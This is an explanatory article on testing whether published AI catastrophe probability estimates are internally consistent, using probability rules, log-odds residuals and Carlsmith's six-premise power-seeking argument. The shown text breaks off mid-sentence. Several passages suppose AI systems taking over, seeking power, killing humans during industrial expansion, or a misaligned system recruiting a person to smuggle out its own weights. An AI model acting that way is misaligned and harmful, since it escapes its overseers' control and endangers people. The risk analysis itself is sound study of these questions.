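# Checking whether published AI catastrophe estimates are internally consistent across takeoff scenarios

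## What does it mean for AI catastrophe estimates to be consistent?

An AI catastrophe estimate, popularly called P(doom), is the probability someone assigns to artificial intelligence causing human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The term began as shorthand among rationalist bloggers and AI researchers and reached the newspapers in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. Public figures now give their estimates in interviews as a single number, known as a headline estimate. These vary widely. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, put the chance below 0.01% in 2024. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going really badly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts it above 95%.

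Nobody can check estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe against the outcome yet. But many of the people who give them also estimate how likely AI is to develop in a certain way, and how likely a catastrophe would be if it did. These scenario estimates limit what the overall probability can be. A person's estimates are consistent (the technical word is "coherent") when together they obey the rules of probability, and checking this takes only arithmetic.

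### Takeoff, misalignment and misuse

Many scenario estimates concern takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, measure takeoff in clock time and use Nick Bostrom's three speeds: slow (decades to centuries), moderate (months to years) and fast (minutes to days). Other authors use "fast" more loosely, and from here on it means months or less unless an author defines it otherwise. Takeoff ends at superintelligence, which the forecasting model *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines as AI "much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks".

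Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) point out in the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that the speed of AI progress affects risk, because quick progress leaves people little calendar time to notice a problem and react to it. The paper also distinguishes misuse, in which a person deliberately instructs an AI system to cause harm against the developer's wishes, from misalignment, in which the AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend.

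### The rules

Let D stand for the catastrophe and S for a scenario. The conditional probability of D given S, written P(D|S), is how likely the catastrophe is assuming the scenario happens.

An event and its complement share all the probability between them:

P(D) + P(not D) = 1

A 30% probability of catastrophe implies a 70% probability of no catastrophe. More generally, if scenarios are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility, their probabilities must sum to 1.

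A part cannot be likelier than the whole:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Human extinction caused by AI is one form of existential catastrophe caused by AI, so nobody can consistently give extinction a probability of 10% and existential catastrophe 8%.

The probability that a whole chain of events happens is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that companies build a very capable AI system by some date, a 40% chance that it is misaligned if they build it, and a 25% chance that it takes over if it is both built and misaligned. The chance that all three happen is then 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 5%. Each probability must be conditional on all the earlier steps. If the forecaster instead uses the overall probability of takeover for the last step, the product is generally not the chance that all three happen.

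For several routes to the same disaster, the rule depends on whether two of them can occur together. If they cannot, their probabilities add:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B)

If they can, adding counts the overlap twice, and the total lies somewhere between the largest route and the sum:

max[P(A), P(B)] ≤ P(A or B) ≤ P(A) + P(B)

If a forecaster gives 8% for a catastrophe through misalignment and 5% for one through misuse, the chance of at least one is between 8% and 13%. It is 8% if misuse leads to catastrophe only in worlds where misalignment does too, and 13% if the two never coincide. If they were independent, it would be 1 − 0.92 × 0.95, or 12.6%. Shah and colleagues call their risk areas neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive, and their example of overlap is a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained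 model. Their two other areas are honest mistakes by AI systems and structural risks, which arise between many actors with no single one at fault. If a forecaster's list leaves out routes such as these, the headline estimate can exceed the sum of the listed routes without contradiction, but it can't be lower than the estimate for the most likely route.

The law of total probability combines the chain rule with addition. Divide the future into scenarios that exclude one another and cover everything. Multiply the chance of each scenario by the chance of catastrophe within it, and add up the products:

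P(D) = Σ P(S) × P(D|S)

The right-hand side, computed from a person's own scenario estimates, is that person's implied total.

### A worked example

Take an invented forecaster, Ruth. She is sure that takeoff will happen this century and gives these numbers for it:

| Takeoff | Chance of this takeoff | Chance of catastrophe if it happens | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 20% | 40% | 8.0% |
| Medium | 50% | 8% | 4.0% |
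| Slow | 30% | 2% | 0.6% |
| All | 100% | | 12.6% |

Ruth's implied total is 12.6%. Asked in an interview for her P(doom) this century, she says 5%.

The inconsistency between the two numbers doesn't show which one is wrong. Ruth could raise her headline to 12.6%, or keep it and revise the table, but the table would need large changes. Even if she ruled out fast takeoff and divided its 20% proportionally between the other two speeds, the implied total would be 5.75%, still above her headline. If she changed only the probability of catastrophe given a fast takeoff, she would have to cut it from 40% to 2%, making a fast takeoff no more dangerous than a slow one. Unless she believes that, she should change the headline.

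The three speeds also need to cover every possibility. Forecasters often give such numbers assuming, without saying so, that takeoff will happen. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 40% chance of no takeoff this century, and no danger without one. Every product in the table is then multiplied by 0.6, and the implied total falls to 7.6%. The inconsistency remains but is much smaller, and the only new information is an assumption that Ruth might easily have left out of an interview.

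### Measuring the gap

The residual is the size of such a clash, measured in log-odds:

residual = logit(stated headline) − logit(implied total), where logit(p) = ln[p / (1 − p)]

For Ruth, as first described, the residual is logit(0.05) − logit(0.126) = −2.944 − (−1.937), or about −1.01. It is negative because her headline estimate is below the implied total. The size of a residual shows how far apart the two numbers are in odds. A residual of 0.69 in either direction means that one number's odds are twice the other's, and a residual of 2.3 means they are ten times the other's. Ruth's stated odds of catastrophe are 1 to 19 and her implied odds are about 1 to 7, so her implied odds are about 2.7 times her stated odds.

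This definition comes from *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026), which uses it to test whether language models' probability judgments obey the law of total probability. Potash prefers log-odds because they count a move from 1% to 2% about the same as a move from 33% to 50%, since each roughly doubles the odds. In percentage points the first move is 1 and the second is 17, so almost anyone with small estimates would pass a check in percentage points, and many AI catastrophe estimates are small. For example, Ruth's 7.6-point gap would give a residual of only 0.31 if it were between 50% and 57.6%.

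A ratio of the two probabilities would also pick up differences between small numbers, but the size of the disagreement would depend on whether we compared the chances of catastrophe or the chances of avoiding it. Ruth's implied chance of catastrophe, 12.6%, is 2.5 times her stated 5%, while her implied chance of avoiding catastrophe, 87.4%, is only 8% below her stated 95%. The difference in log-odds is the same size for both comparisons and only changes sign.

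Log-odds don't work at the extremes because the logit of 0% or 100% is infinite. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has given a P(doom) of zero, and any positive implied total would give that estimate an infinite residual. Potash avoids this problem by raising every probability below 1% to 1% and lowering every one above 99% to 99%. This is too coarse for headline estimates because it would erase the difference between 1% and LeCun's 0.01%.

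Small residuals deserve little attention because people round their estimates. Someone who says 5% but would have been equally happy with 6% has an uncertainty of about 0.2 in log-odds from rounding alone. If a person gives ranges, their estimates should count as consistent when some choice of numbers within those ranges satisfies the rules. Ruth's estimates would have been consistent if she had answered "5 to 15%".

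### Testing a headline against one scenario

Few public figures fill in a whole table. More often a reader has a headline, the chance of one scenario, and perhaps a remark about how dangerous that scenario would be. This is enough for a test. Catastrophe in scenario S is a part of catastrophe as a whole, so

P(S) × P(D|S) = P(S and D) ≤ P(D)

and dividing by P(S) gives

P(D|S) ≤ P(D) / P(S)

Ruth's overall estimate of catastrophe is 5%, and she gives fast takeoff a 20% probability. The probability of catastrophe given a fast takeoff can then be at most 5/20, or 25%, whatever she estimates for the medium and slow cases. She put it at 40%, so these three numbers are inconsistent.

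The bound is weaker than the full calculation because it leaves out the risk from every other scenario. Under the second reading of Ruth's numbers, which includes a 40% chance of no takeoff, fast takeoff has only a 12% probability, so the bound on the chance of catastrophe given fast takeoff rises to about 42%. Her estimate of 40% for that chance is within the bound, although the implied total of 7.6% still exceeds her headline estimate. If a scenario is no likelier than the catastrophe itself, the bound is 100% or more and rules out nothing. The bound mainly exposes inconsistencies when someone combines a low headline estimate with a scenario they consider fairly likely and very dangerous.

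High headlines face the mirror image. Applying the same bound to the absence of catastrophe gives

P(D|S) ≥ 1 − [1 − P(D)] / P(S)

Someone who puts the overall chance of catastrophe at 95% and the chance of a slow takeoff at 30% must think a slow takeoff is at least 83% likely to end in catastrophe. This may surprise someone whose 95% estimate is based mainly on fast takeoffs.

Another quick test works when someone says how dangerous each scenario is but not how likely it is. The implied total is a weighted average of the conditional probabilities, so the headline estimate must fall between the lowest and the highest of them. Ruth's estimate must fall between 2% and 40%. Her 5% passes, and we can tell it is too low only by using the probabilities she gives the scenarios.

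### Why the rules bind

The classic reason for obeying these rules is the Dutch book argument. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money for one side however things turn out. The argument goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey's essay "Truth and Probability" (1926) and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti's *La prévision* (1937). Ramsey mentioned only in passing that a person whose degrees of belief broke the laws of probability "could have a book made against him by a cunning bettor". De Finetti treated a degree of belief as the price at which a person would buy or sell a bet, and called beliefs "incoherent" if they exposed the person to a Dutch book.

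A supplement in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the simplest case of inconsistent estimates. Someone assigns probability 0.51 to a statement and 0.51 to its negation. This person will pay $0.51 for a $1 bet on each, or $1.02 in total. Exactly one bet will pay out, so they lose two cents whether or not the statement is true.

Ruth is in the same position. Her headline estimate is 5%, so she should be willing to sell, for 5 cents, a bet that pays $1 if there is a catastrophe. Her scenario numbers imply an 8% chance of a fast takeoff that ends in catastrophe, so she should also be willing to buy, for 8 cents, a bet that pays $1 if that happens. Making both trades costs her 3 cents. She loses that amount if there is no catastrophe, because neither bet pays, and also if a fast takeoff ends in catastrophe, because she collects $1 and pays out $1. If catastrophe comes some other way,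 she pays out $1 and collects nothing, so she loses $1.03.

The general theorem is that any set of betting prices that violates the probability axioms allows a book of this kind. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved a converse in 1955: prices that satisfy the axioms do not allow one. The encyclopedia's full entry, *Dutch Book Arguments*, also covers the objections. Ruth can refuse to bet. She may never meet a clever bookmaker, and a foolish one might take the wrong side and give her a sure gain. Nobody could collect on a bet that humans will go extinct. For these reasons, many philosophers now read the argument as a way of showing a defect in the beliefs themselves, with the bets as an illustration. On that reading, the defect is that Ruth prices a catastrophe at 5 cents and one particular kind of catastrophe at 8 cents. People form opinions with limited time, so someone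 who has handled the evidence sensibly may still hold inconsistent estimates. But she cannot use all of them to make a decision, because the answer would depend on which ones she consulted.

### Consistent and wrong

Consistent estimates can still be badly wrong. Suppose a man gives a 90% chance that a fast takeoff happens next Tuesday, is certain that it would kill everyone, and sees no danger otherwise. He therefore states a headline estimate of 90%. His residual is exactly zero, and no bookmaker can make a Dutch book against him. Yet his forecast is absurd, and Tuesday will very probably pass without a takeoff. Conversely, Ruth's numbers contradict one another, but any one of them may still be close to the truth.

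A headline estimate on its own cannot be inconsistent, because any number from 0% to 100% fits some complete and coherent set of beliefs about the future. This is true of both LeCun's estimate and Yudkowsky's. They disagree about the world, and the rules of probability cannot settle which of them is right. Combining different people's numbers does not reveal a contradiction either. Suppose a reader multiplies one person's probability of a fast takeoff by a second person's probability of catastrophe given a fast takeoff, and the product is larger than a third person's headline estimate. This is not a contradiction, because none of the three has asserted all of the numbers.

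Numbers that one person gave years apart raise a similar problem. Someone who said 10% in 2022 and 40% in 2026 may have learned something in between, and *Dutch Book Arguments* does not treat a mere change of confidence over time as a fault. Philosophers have built Dutch books against people who change their minds badly, but these work only if the person has settled in advance on a faulty rule for responding to new evidence. If an old scenario estimate conflicts with a new headline estimate, the conflict may therefore reflect only a change of mind. There is no fixed limit on how old an estimate can be, because it depends on whether the person had reason to revise one of the numbers in the meantime, and in AI a single year can provide many reasons. A charge of inconsistency requires numbers that one person held during the same period about the same event. It can be hard to establish that the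 event is the same, because "doom" means extinction to some speakers and a lasting loss of human control to others.

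## When do two published numbers refer to the same event?

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had trained AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ..." (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed him and gave his own estimate of the chance that AI will kill all humans. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," he wrote, according to Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*. He rated the risk from existing models as low.

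Two days after the resignation, Chen (2026) published *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, which combined Hubinger's 10% probability with Coxon's 2030 date and attributed both to Coxon. Coxon's sentence contains no probability, and Hubinger's estimate covers the decade ending in September 2036. A reader comparing that headline with Hubinger's post would wrongly conclude that Coxon and Hubinger disagree.

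A complete estimate specifies an outcome, a deadline, whether it assumes AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across cognitive work), and which causes count as "from AI". People often leave some of these out when they give estimates. Filling them in resolves many apparent contradictions, and occasionally shows that two estimates with the same number contradict each other.

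### Extinction, takeover and mass death

Geoffrey Hinton often gives the range 10% to 20%, but not always for the same event. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports it as his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction. In an interview that Fortune quoted, however, he gave a "10% to 20% chance that these things will take over", which is a different event because AI systems could take control of the world and leave people alive. Hinton has used the range for extinction too. Madhyamam Online's *AI could pose an existential threat* reports that he gave it on BBC radio for extinction within 30 years, and 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese account of his October 2026 interview with the *Guardian*, reports that he gave it for extinction in the coming decades.

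To turn a probability of takeover into a probability of extinction, we need the probability that a takeover kills everyone. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by Ryan Greenblatt, puts it at around 25%. Greenblatt thinks that AI systems with all the power and no motive to keep humans alive would kill everyone, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. But sparing people would take well under a billionth of such systems' eventual resources, so even a faint motive might be enough, and he thinks there is about an 85% chance they would have one. He estimates a 15% chance of extinction through industrial expansion, 4% through AI systems that are actively motivated to kill people, and about 5% through the takeover itself if expansion doesn't kill everyone first.

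If 25% of takeovers lead to extinction, Hinton's 10% to 20% for takeover becomes 2.5% to 5% for extinction through takeover. A reader commenting on the notes puts the chance that the AI systems would care even a little at no more than 10% to 15%. If Greenblatt is right about what uncaring systems would do, extinction would then follow at least 85% of takeovers, and Hinton's range would become at least 8.5% to 17%. The choice of conversion factor therefore changes the extinction estimate more than the choice of a figure within Hinton's range does.

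The same arithmetic can reveal a conflict between identical estimates. Suppose someone puts both takeover and extinction at 10% to 20%, and accepts Greenblatt's 25% for extinction given takeover. Takeover then contributes at most 5 percentage points to the probability of extinction, so at least 5 more must come from something else, such as people using AI to engineer a virus. Someone who thinks extinction can only happen through takeover can't consistently hold all three estimates.

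Greenblatt also expects about 50% of people to die in a takeover. This is an average share of deaths, so it isn't comparable with a probability. He gets it by combining a 25% chance that everyone dies with a 75% chance of other outcomes in which about 35% of people die on average:

0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 35% ≈ 51%

The average doesn't give the chance of mass death, which depends on how many deaths count as mass death and how they are spread across the outcomes. Greenblatt's 25% extinction estimate also has an unusual deadline, since it counts any extinction that a takeover causes within 300 years. A takeover in 2035 that led to extinction in 2200 would count towards his estimate but not towards Hubinger's ten-year estimate.

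### Catastrophe and existential catastrophe

"Catastrophe" can also mean a disaster from which humanity recovers. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate the two ideas in an analysis of the ways AI could fail. They count three permanent outcomes as existential:

- extinction, meaning that no living humans remain;
- irreversible collapse, in which humans may survive but permanently lose the capacity to sustain or rebuild a viable civilisation;
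- permanent disempowerment, in which humans lose meaningful influence over the future and any realistic way to regain it, perhaps while remaining numerous and prosperous.

Let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe that AI helps to cause, and E the event that at least one of these permanent outcomes occurs. Let Q be the probability of avoiding all three if C happens. Then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E and not C)

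The paper assigns no numbers, but suppose there is a 20% chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe and, if one happens, a 70% chance of avoiding a permanent outcome. The chance of a permanent outcome through such a catastrophe is then 0.20 × 0.30, or 6%. If there is also a 4% chance of a permanent outcome without such a catastrophe, the total existential risk is 10%. Someone who gives estimates of 20% for catastrophe and 10% for existential catastrophe may therefore be consistent.

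The last term, which covers existential outcomes that don't begin with a civilisation-scale catastrophe, is easy to forget. Sienicki and Sienicki's main example is gradual disempowerment, in which people and institutions hand over decisions to AI systems one at a time, each for sensible reasons, until they can no longer take back control. Suppose someone gives 8% to this route, 5% to a civilisation-scale catastrophe, and 40% to a permanent outcome if such a catastrophe happens. Their existential total is 8% plus 40% of 5%, or 10%, which is twice their figure for catastrophe. That would be impossible if every existential outcome began with a civilisation-scale catastrophe.

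Multiplying the probabilities of avoiding each of the three outcomes won't necessarily give Q, because the outcomes may depend on one another. For example, a collapse that destroys a society's institutions might also make it harder for people to regain control from AI.

In a rough exercise using comparable historical events, Freitas Groff (2023) expects existential risk to fall between the probability of extinction and the degree of control that AI gains over the world. Only the lower limit follows from the rules of probability. The upper limit is a reasonable expectation about takeover, but someone who worries mainly about misuse could give a higher estimate without contradicting themselves.

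### Deadlines

Extending the deadline can't lower the probability of extinction, because extinction by 2036 is also extinction by 2100. Hubinger's figure therefore implies a probability of more than 10% by 2100, and how much more depends on when he thinks the danger comes.

The simplest conversion assumes the same risk every year. If p is the probability over ten years, then over T years it is

P(T) = 1 − (1 − p)^(T/10)

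With p at 10%, the yearly risk is about 1.05%, which gives 4.4% by the end of 2030, 27% over thirty years and 54% by the end of 2100. If Chen's headline figure of 10% by 2030 means by the end of that year, it implies about 22% over Hubinger's decade, roughly double the headline figure.

Constant yearly risk is a poor fit for someone who expects the danger to come with takeoff. Suppose instead that AI can cause extinction only during a short takeoff, and that takeoff is equally dangerous whenever it happens. The ten-year figure then grows only as fast as the chance that takeoff has happened:

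P(extinction by 2100) = P(extinction by 2036) × P(takeoff by 2100) / P(takeoff by 2036)

The table starts from 10% by 2036 in every row. The takeoff probabilities are invented.

| Assumption | Takeoff by 2036 | Takeoff by 2100 | Extinction if takeoff happens | Extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same risk every year | – | – | – | 54% |
| Takeoff very likely soon | 90% | 95% | 11% | 10.6% |
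| Even chance of takeoff soon | 50% | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Takeoff unlikely soon but deadly | 12.5% | 80% | 80% | 64% |

A short takeoff usually lowers the long-range figure, since most of the danger may be over within the decade. The last row shows a higher figure because most of the dangerous period still lies ahead in 2036. Hubinger worries about future systems that improve themselves beyond human control, so the takeoff rows model his view better than the first row does. But nobody can choose among them without his probabilities for takeoff. A critic who multiplied his figure up to 54% and accused him of understating his P(doom) would be testing their own assumption.

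On the BBC's *Newsnight* in September 2026, Hinton discussed the claim that AI had a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years. 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026) reports that he called 10% a not unreasonable estimate but added that nobody knows how to make a sensible one. A month later, he gave a figure of 10% to 20% for the coming decades. If "the coming decades" means thirty years, a constant risk of 10% per decade would add up to 27%, above the top of his range. The two statements are then consistent only if the risk falls after the first decade. Even at 20%, the chance of extinction in the following twenty years, given survival until then, would be 10/90, or about 11%.

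This is close to what Hinton seems to believe. He told *Newsnight* that he used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years off, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or less. So there is no contradiction here, and a fine-grained test would be unfair to him anyway. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) quotes him telling CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". He told the *Guardian* that he wasn't predicting anything, only conveying that something extremely serious could happen.

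### Estimates that assume AGI

Some estimates apply only to futures in which someone builds AGI or superintelligence. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, wrote that he expects humans to lose control permanently "if we build superintelligence without more robust alignment". Axios quotes this alongside other people's P(doom) figures, but it isn't a P(doom) figure because it doesn't include the probability that the condition comes true. If "expect" means at least 50%, a reader who thinks the condition is 20% likely gets at least a 10% chance of losing control by this route, while a reader who thinks it is 90% likely gets at least 45%.

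The law of total probability converts an estimate that assumes AGI into an unconditional one, using the chance of AGI by the deadline and the risk of catastrophe without AGI. Suppose a forecaster puts catastrophe by 2050 at 20% if AGI arrives by then and 1% if it doesn't, and gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving by then. The unconditional estimate is 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 1%, or 12.4%. If an interviewer reported "20%" one month and "12%" the next, the forecaster would seem to have become more optimistic, even though their beliefs hadn't changed.

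The conversion also works backwards. If Hubinger thought superintelligence had a 50% chance of arriving within the decade, and that only superintelligence could kill everyone, his figure would imply a more than 20% chance of extinction by 2036 if it does arrive. With an 80% chance of arrival, the implied chance would be more than 12.5%.

Equal conditional and unconditional estimates can also be a warning sign. Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next ten years at 10%, puts it at 10% if AGI arrives in that time, and gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving. Scenarios with AGI then contribute 5 percentage points to the overall risk. The other 5 must come from scenarios without AGI, which are equally likely, so the risk in those must also be 10%. This implies that AGI makes no difference to the risk. Few people who worry about AGI would accept that, so one of the three numbers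 probably needs to change.

The deadline has to apply to the catastrophe as well as to AGI. The estimate "If we build AGI by 2036, there is a 20% chance of catastrophe" may include a disaster in 2060. Multiplying that 20% by the chance of AGI by 2036 gives the chance that AGI arrives by then and a catastrophe eventually follows, which can be much higher than the chance of a catastrophe by 2036.

### Which causes count as "from AI"?

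Hubinger wrote that AI could kill all humans, which most naturally means that AI systems would do it after escaping human control. The wording doesn't quite exclude a terrorist who uses AI to design a virus. Hinton mentioned both cyberattacks and deadly viruses developed by AI when *Newsnight* asked him how the disaster could happen. Sienicki and Sienicki include misuse, failures within organisations and competitive pressure to deploy unsafe systems. If two countries fought a nuclear war because one was about to build superintelligence, some people would call that an AI catastrophe and others a nuclear war.

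If two estimates have the same outcome and deadline, but one counts only some of the causes the other counts, the narrower event is part of the wider one. Someone who estimates a 6% chance of extinction through AI takeover and a 10% chance of extinction caused by AI in any way is therefore consistent. The 4-point difference is the chance that AI causes extinction without a takeover.

Published estimates often differ in both cause and outcome. Scribner reproduces expert estimates of catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030, collected by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland. The experts gave 21.5% for harm from dangerous AI capabilities, 21% for cyberattacks and weapons, and 12.8% for false information. All three exceed the 10% minimum in Hubinger's estimate and have a nearer deadline, but catastrophic harm from false information could fall far short of extinction. Dario Amodei's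 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" leaves the outcome, deadline and causes open. Even if he and Hubinger meant the same event, 25% would be consistent with Hubinger's "more than 10%".

### Deciding whether two numbers can be compared

1. Find the speaker's own words and write each number out in full: the probability of this outcome, by this date, from these causes, on this assumption. Mark whatever the speaker left open.
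2. If the two descriptions match, compare the numbers directly, allowing for ranges and rounding.
3. If one event is part of the other, check only that the part is no likelier than the whole.
4. Otherwise look for the missing link, such as the chance of AGI or the chance that a takeover kills everyone. If the speaker has never given it, try every value they could reasonably hold, and claim a contradiction only if none of them makes the numbers fit.

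## Do step-by-step estimates multiply out to their authors' headline numbers?

Estimates are easiest to check when they list every step on one route to catastrophe and keep the same outcome and deadline throughout. The best-known example is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and now at Anthropic. It breaks the argument for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gives each a probability.

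The premises concern what he calls APS systems. These AI systems beat the best humans at some tasks that give real power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans and understand what they could do with power over people.

| Premise | What it claims | Probability if all earlier premises hold | Chance that all premises so far hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | By 2070, building APS systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
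| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| High-impact failures | Some deployed APS systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
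| Catastrophe | That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or 5.1%, and Carlsmith's headline was about 5%.

Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true. Carlsmith's overall chance that AI disempowers humanity by this route is 5.4%. The 40% in the disempowerment row is the chance of disempowerment given that misaligned systems have already done $1 trillion of damage. Someone who thought disempowerment was 5% likely overall, and entered 5% in that row, would get a total of 0.6%, because the 5% already accounts for the earlier premises and the multiplication would count them again.

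Carlsmith gives a 20% chance that incentives to build planning agents are weak, because collections of specialised systems might do most of the work that seems to need such an agent. He expects it to be hard to control a system's objectives precisely. But he is less sure that dangerous systems would still look attractive to deploy, since testing should expose many of them. He also expects smaller accidents to give people some warning before one that does a trillion dollars of damage.

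Carlsmith checks the total in an appendix with a shorter argument, which drops the incentives premise and merges the last three premises into one. The three remaining premises have probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. He also rounds this to 5%. Strictly, the two versions conflict, because every scenario that satisfies the six premises also satisfies the three, so the shorter argument can't be less likely than the longer one. But the residual is only −0.13, and raising the 20% to 23% would remove it. Carlsmith says that small differences are "in the noise", and that his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

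### Catastrophes that bypass a premise

The product is a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, because a catastrophe can happen even if one of the premises is false. For example, a laboratory might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity when nobody has a strong incentive to, or deploy one by accident. Carlsmith would add "a percentage point or two" for such cases, which brings his total to between 6% and 7%. His total excludes catastrophes in which people misuse AI.

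A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested that the method produced numbers that were too low, and Carlsmith replied by checking which premises a catastrophe could bypass. Almost any takeover by misaligned AI involves high-impact failures, disempowerment and catastrophe, so those three premises exclude very little. The timelines premise is also fairly easy to satisfy. The remaining premises are incentives and alignment difficulty, and Carlsmith doubted that the cases he could think of where one of them is false made up more than about half of the risk.

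If a share *b* of someone's total risk bypasses the premises, then

total = product / (1 − b)

If *b*, the share of total risk that the multiplied steps leave out, is one half, Carlsmith's 5.1% becomes 10.3%. He adds only one or two percentage points himself, which implies a *b* of between 16% and 28%.

### Carlsmith's later estimates

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, but he didn't publish new values for the premises. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) compares his 2021 values with a group of superforecasters' probabilities for the same premises, but it doesn't give new values of his own either.

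Comparing the product of the old probabilities with the new headline figure would therefore mix estimates from two dates. If the new figure covers only scenarios that satisfy all six premises, greater confidence that people will build APS systems can't fully explain the increase, because raising both timelines and incentives to 100% gives only 9.9%. He must also have become more pessimistic about at least one of the later premises. The changes could have been modest, since raising each of the first five probabilities by 15% of its value (65% to 75%, 40% to 46%, and so on) gives 10.4%. If the new figure includes catastrophes that bypass a premise, smaller changes would be enough.

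His most recent figure is vaguer. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he puts a "double-digit" probability on the technology that companies like Anthropic are building "destroying the entire future of the human species". This could mean anything from 10% to 99% and has no deadline or premises, so it is compatible with his 2022 figure but can't be tested against his model.

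### Recomputing the reviewers' estimates

Open Philanthropy asked other researchers to review the report and give their own probabilities. Carlsmith's *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* collects twelve public reviews, written between 2021 and 2023, with a table of each reviewer's premise values and overall estimate. These reviews are unusually useful for a consistency check because each reviewer gave all their estimates at one time, for the same premises and deadline.

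Nine of the twelve gave all six probabilities and a definite headline estimate. The products and residuals below are recomputed from their entries, with Carlsmith's 2021 numbers included for comparison.

| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Product | Stated | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 43.5% | 65% | +0.88 |
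| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30.0% | 30% | 0.00 |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11.4% | 12% | +0.06 |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9.0% | 9% | 0.00 |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5.1% | 5% | −0.03 |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% | −0.01 |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% | 2% | −0.13 |
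| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.52% | 0.5% | −0.04 |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.41% | 0.4% | −0.01 |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.000022% | 0.00002% | −0.10 |

Eight of the nine reviewers' headlines are within 0.13 of their products in log-odds. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions* asked only for "a loose sense" of what reviewers thought of each claim, so gaps of this size aren't meaningful. Catastrophes that bypass a premise could explain a headline above the product, but not one below it. All the headlines that fall below their products do so by amounts small enough to come from rounding.

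The other three reviewers need separate treatment because their entries are incomplete or inexact.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used a three-step argument like the one in Carlsmith's appendix. He gave 85% for timelines, 95% for alignment difficulty if APS systems are feasible, and 95% for catastrophe if both of those hold. The product, 76.7%, agrees with the table's headline figure of "more than 77%", but that headline has no upper limit. If Soares had 90% in mind, his residual would be 1.0, larger than Kokotajlo's. He thinks the product is too low, partly because some catastrophes don't quite fit the three steps. Most of his disagreement with Carlsmith is about the last step, which Carlsmith puts at 20%.

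David Wallace, a philosopher of physics, gave 10%, 80%, 30%, 95% and 75% for the first five premises but no probability for the sixth, that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. The five multiply to 1.7%, and a sixth probability couldn't raise that. His headline of 2% is therefore slightly too high if taken literally, with a residual of at least 0.16. It matches as a rounded figure if he thinks the sixth premise is at least 88% likely, because the product would then be at least 1.5%, which rounds to 2%.

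Anonymous 2, an academic computer scientist, gave mostly inequalities and no figure for alignment difficulty. The table lists the reviewer's timelines estimate as more than 99%, with notes that the reviewer may have meant 0.99% and may have misread the catastrophe premise. The reviewer gave 50% for incentives, far less than 1% for disempowerment and far less than 0.1% for catastrophe, so the product is below 0.0005% even with 100% for every other premise. This is consistent with the headline of "less than 0.001%", but there is no meaningful residual to calculate.

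### Kokotajlo's missing 21 points

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, is the only reviewer with a large gap. His premises give

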